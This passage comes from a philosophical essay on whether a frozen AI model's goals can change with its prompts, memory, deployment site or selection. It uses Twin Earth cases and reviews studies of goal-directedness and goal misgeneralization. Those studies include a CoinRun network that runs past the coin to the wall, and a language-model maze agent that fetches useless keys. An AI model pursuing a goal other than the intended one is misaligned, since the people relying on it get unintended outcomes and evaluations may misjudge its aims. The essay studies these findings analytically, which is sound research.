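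Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, the model would learn the same weights. They use the example against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models' outputs have a derived meaning because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The example is less effective against externalists, who don't conclude that Oscar's words are meaningless just because his brain would have been the same if he had grown up with XYZ. But it does show that nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a model had learned English or English\*.

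If the outputs are meaningless because the machine lacks concepts and intentions, the new tank-keeper presumably has no goal about either liquid. The prompt would still mean what the engineer meant by it, just as a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original. The machine would be a tool for carrying out the engineer's goal.

### What can change after training

If the model does have a goal, the next question is whether Twin Earth could change it without changing the weights. Causal theories would look for a new source of information, Burge's followers for a new community, and selection theories for a new use. Different parts of the system could supply these:

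| What changes | New causal source? | Community to defer to? | Selection for a new use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | While the prompt lasts | Yes, if local people wrote it | No, but it can assign a new task |
| Retrieved documents | While the system is using them | Yes, if local people wrote them | No |
| External memory | Yes, and it can last for years | Yes, if it records local usage | Yes, if someone keeps the notes that work |
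| Users and owners | Only through what they type or connect | Yes, if the model accepts their corrections | Yes, if they keep the model because it works |

A new prompt is the quickest way to change the goal. If an engineer from Twin Earth types "keep the tank full of water", the engineer means XYZ by "water". If the model's goal inherits the meaning of its instructions, the goal is about XYZ as soon as the model reads them. The old prompt had the same wording, so two systems could have identical weights and identically worded prompts and still have different goals. Someone has replaced one instruction with another that looks the same, so the content of the old goal hasn't drifted.

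Retrieved documents are pages that the system looks up and adds to its prompt. A local maintenance manual would add information about XYZ, but this would normally be gone when the task ended. During the task, the model might combine an instruction about H2O with a manual about XYZ, as Oscar combined his plan for a pond with his belief about the hose.

External memory is the closest that a frozen model comes to Oscar's new habits and memories. Suppose the model keeps notes on the density, price and suppliers of "water" and consults them whenever it orders more. After ten years it has thousands of entries, all from dealings with XYZ. XYZ could then be the dominant source of what the system knows about its liquid. But it is unclear whether the notes are part of the thinker. Cappelen and Dever point out that programs have less definite boundaries than people, because they divide easily into parts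 and combine with other programs. The thinker may have gone through a slow switch if it includes the notes, but if it is only the model, it is in the same position after ten years as on its first night, except that it has more notes to read.

Unlike the original tank-keeper, a language model can accept a correction. It might agree with a user who says that everyone on Twin Earth calls this liquid water. The next conversation starts without that correction unless the system has stored it. But Burge's patient deferred to his community before the doctor taught him anything, so a willingness to accept correction may be enough for deference. However, the model might accept corrections from people on either planet, and then its willingness wouldn't determine which community it defers to.

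Selection can also continue after training. Rhee writes that, for Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, reference requires both the right informational links to the world and a history of selection that gives an internal state the function of carrying that information. A frozen model normally gets that history from its training. But suppose a company on Twin Earth tried twenty frozen models and kept the one that best maintained its supply of XYZ. That model would have a recent history of selection for dealing with XYZ, even though nobody had changed its weights.

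### One file on two planets

Engineers can also run the same weights on both planets at once. Cappelen and Dever imagine that someone emails a network trained in Oslo on photographs of ducks to Austin, Texas, and ask whether the copy's states are also about ducks. The natural answer is yes, because its weights come from the same training. By the same reasoning, if someone sent a copy of the tank-keeper's model to Twin Earth, its word "water" would still refer to H2O when it arrived.

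Another of their examples is Lockdown, a program that judges whether it is safe to go outdoors. A copy in Oslo may output "safe" while a copy in Stockholm outputs "unsafe". The outputs don't contradict each other, because each is about the city where that copy is running. Two tank-keepers with identical prompts are partly like this, because "the tank" refers to a different tank for each. If "water" also worked this way, each would have the goal of filling its tank with the local liquid. Burge denied that the human word works this way, and nothing in the file shows whether the model's word does.

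If a copy's surroundings help determine its goal, the weights file alone doesn't determine a single goal. A company could test a copy on Earth and correctly conclude that it aims to keep its tank full of H2O, but be wrong to assume the same of an identical copy on Twin Earth.

The two copies might also share a notes file. A note about the price of XYZ could then affect how much H2O the copy on Earth buys. Each copy would be like someone who mixes up the cousins called Vinnie, although neither copy has moved.

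### The coin and the wall

Researchers have tested how networks with fixed weights behave when their environment changes, usually in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), a well-known early example, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, and the network earned a reward for reaching it. The researchers then put the coin in random places and let the network play without further learning. It still got past the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the wall. If even a few per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the network missed it much less often.

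The network's weights were the same in the test as at the end of training, so it must already have had the disposition to run to the wall wherever the coin was. Moving the coin revealed this disposition rather than giving the network a new goal, much as the election revealed whether the clerk was devoted to Alvarez or to the mayor's office.

If a goal is whatever a system is disposed to bring about, the network's goal was always to reach the end of the level. If a goal depends on what training rewarded, the goal was always to get the coin, and the network was pursuing it badly, like a magnetic bacterium in the wrong hemisphere. The goal may also have been indeterminate, because getting the coin and reaching the end went together in every training level, so training never required the network to distinguish them.

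If the network's goal was indeterminate between the coin and the wall, then on Field's account of partial reference, a run that ended at both would have fulfilled it, while a run past the coin to the wall would neither determinately fulfil it nor determinately frustrate it. The levels with randomly placed coins support this reading, because they suggest that the original training left open whether the goal was the coin or the wall, and that a little more variety would have settled it. For the goal to have really shifted, the new levels would have to have changed its content even though the network learned nothing from them.

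### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. One definition they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), is roughly that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards some cheese in a maze would score much higher than one that wanders at random.

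Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the mouse's path doesn't show exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to stop its hunger. Researchers could swap the cheese for another food, but further distinctions would always remain. And if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a wandering mouse looks the same as one that is searching.

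Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system is enough to identify its goal. They argue that a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow, so a goal is partly "defined by the external environment". They also trained classifiers to tell from a simple network's weights which of two tasks it had learned. In experiments with up to 1,000 networks, the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that a network can realise the same goal in too many different ways for the weights to reveal it.

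The experiment covers only simple networks and artificial tasks, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. An externalist can also accept that goals aren't visible in the weights without concluding that goals depend on the observer. If a system's history helps to fix its goal, an objective account of that goal would have to include the history. Fine distinctions between possible goals are a harder problem, because some may not correspond to anything in the system, its history or its surroundings. But this shows only that goals are partly indeterminate, and whether a mouse wants food or a way out of the maze can still be a matter of fact.

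### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to improve on purely behavioural tests by also examining a model's activations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. Each maze was a block of text with one symbol per cell. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. There were ten mazes for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each maze ten times, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

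The model chose the best move less often in larger and denser mazes. But reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore wasn't just heading for a familiar side, as the CoinRun network seems to have done.

The researchers then added keys to some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. About 97% of its moves were the best available, but 75% of the remaining moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

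One could say that the model has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. Or it might have only the goal of reaching the marked square but tend to expect keys to be useful, as they are in most games. The results fit both descriptions. They don't suggest that the model gained a new goal when keys became useless, since its weights stayed the same and it was probably already attracted to keys.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict particular facts from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its next move, its activations held less information about the layout and more about that move.

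Such probes can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. If the model walks to the wrong square and its internal map puts the goal there, it is probably lost, not pursuing something else. But the probes don't show what the map represents. Suppose a warehouse sends the model the same blocks of text it received in a computer game, but uses its moves to guide a robot to a shelf. The activations and every probe result would be the same. Yet the model would fulfil its goal by reaching a marked square in the game and by getting the robot to a shelf in the warehouse. To find out which goal the model had, researchers would need to know where the text came from and what the model's moves controlled.
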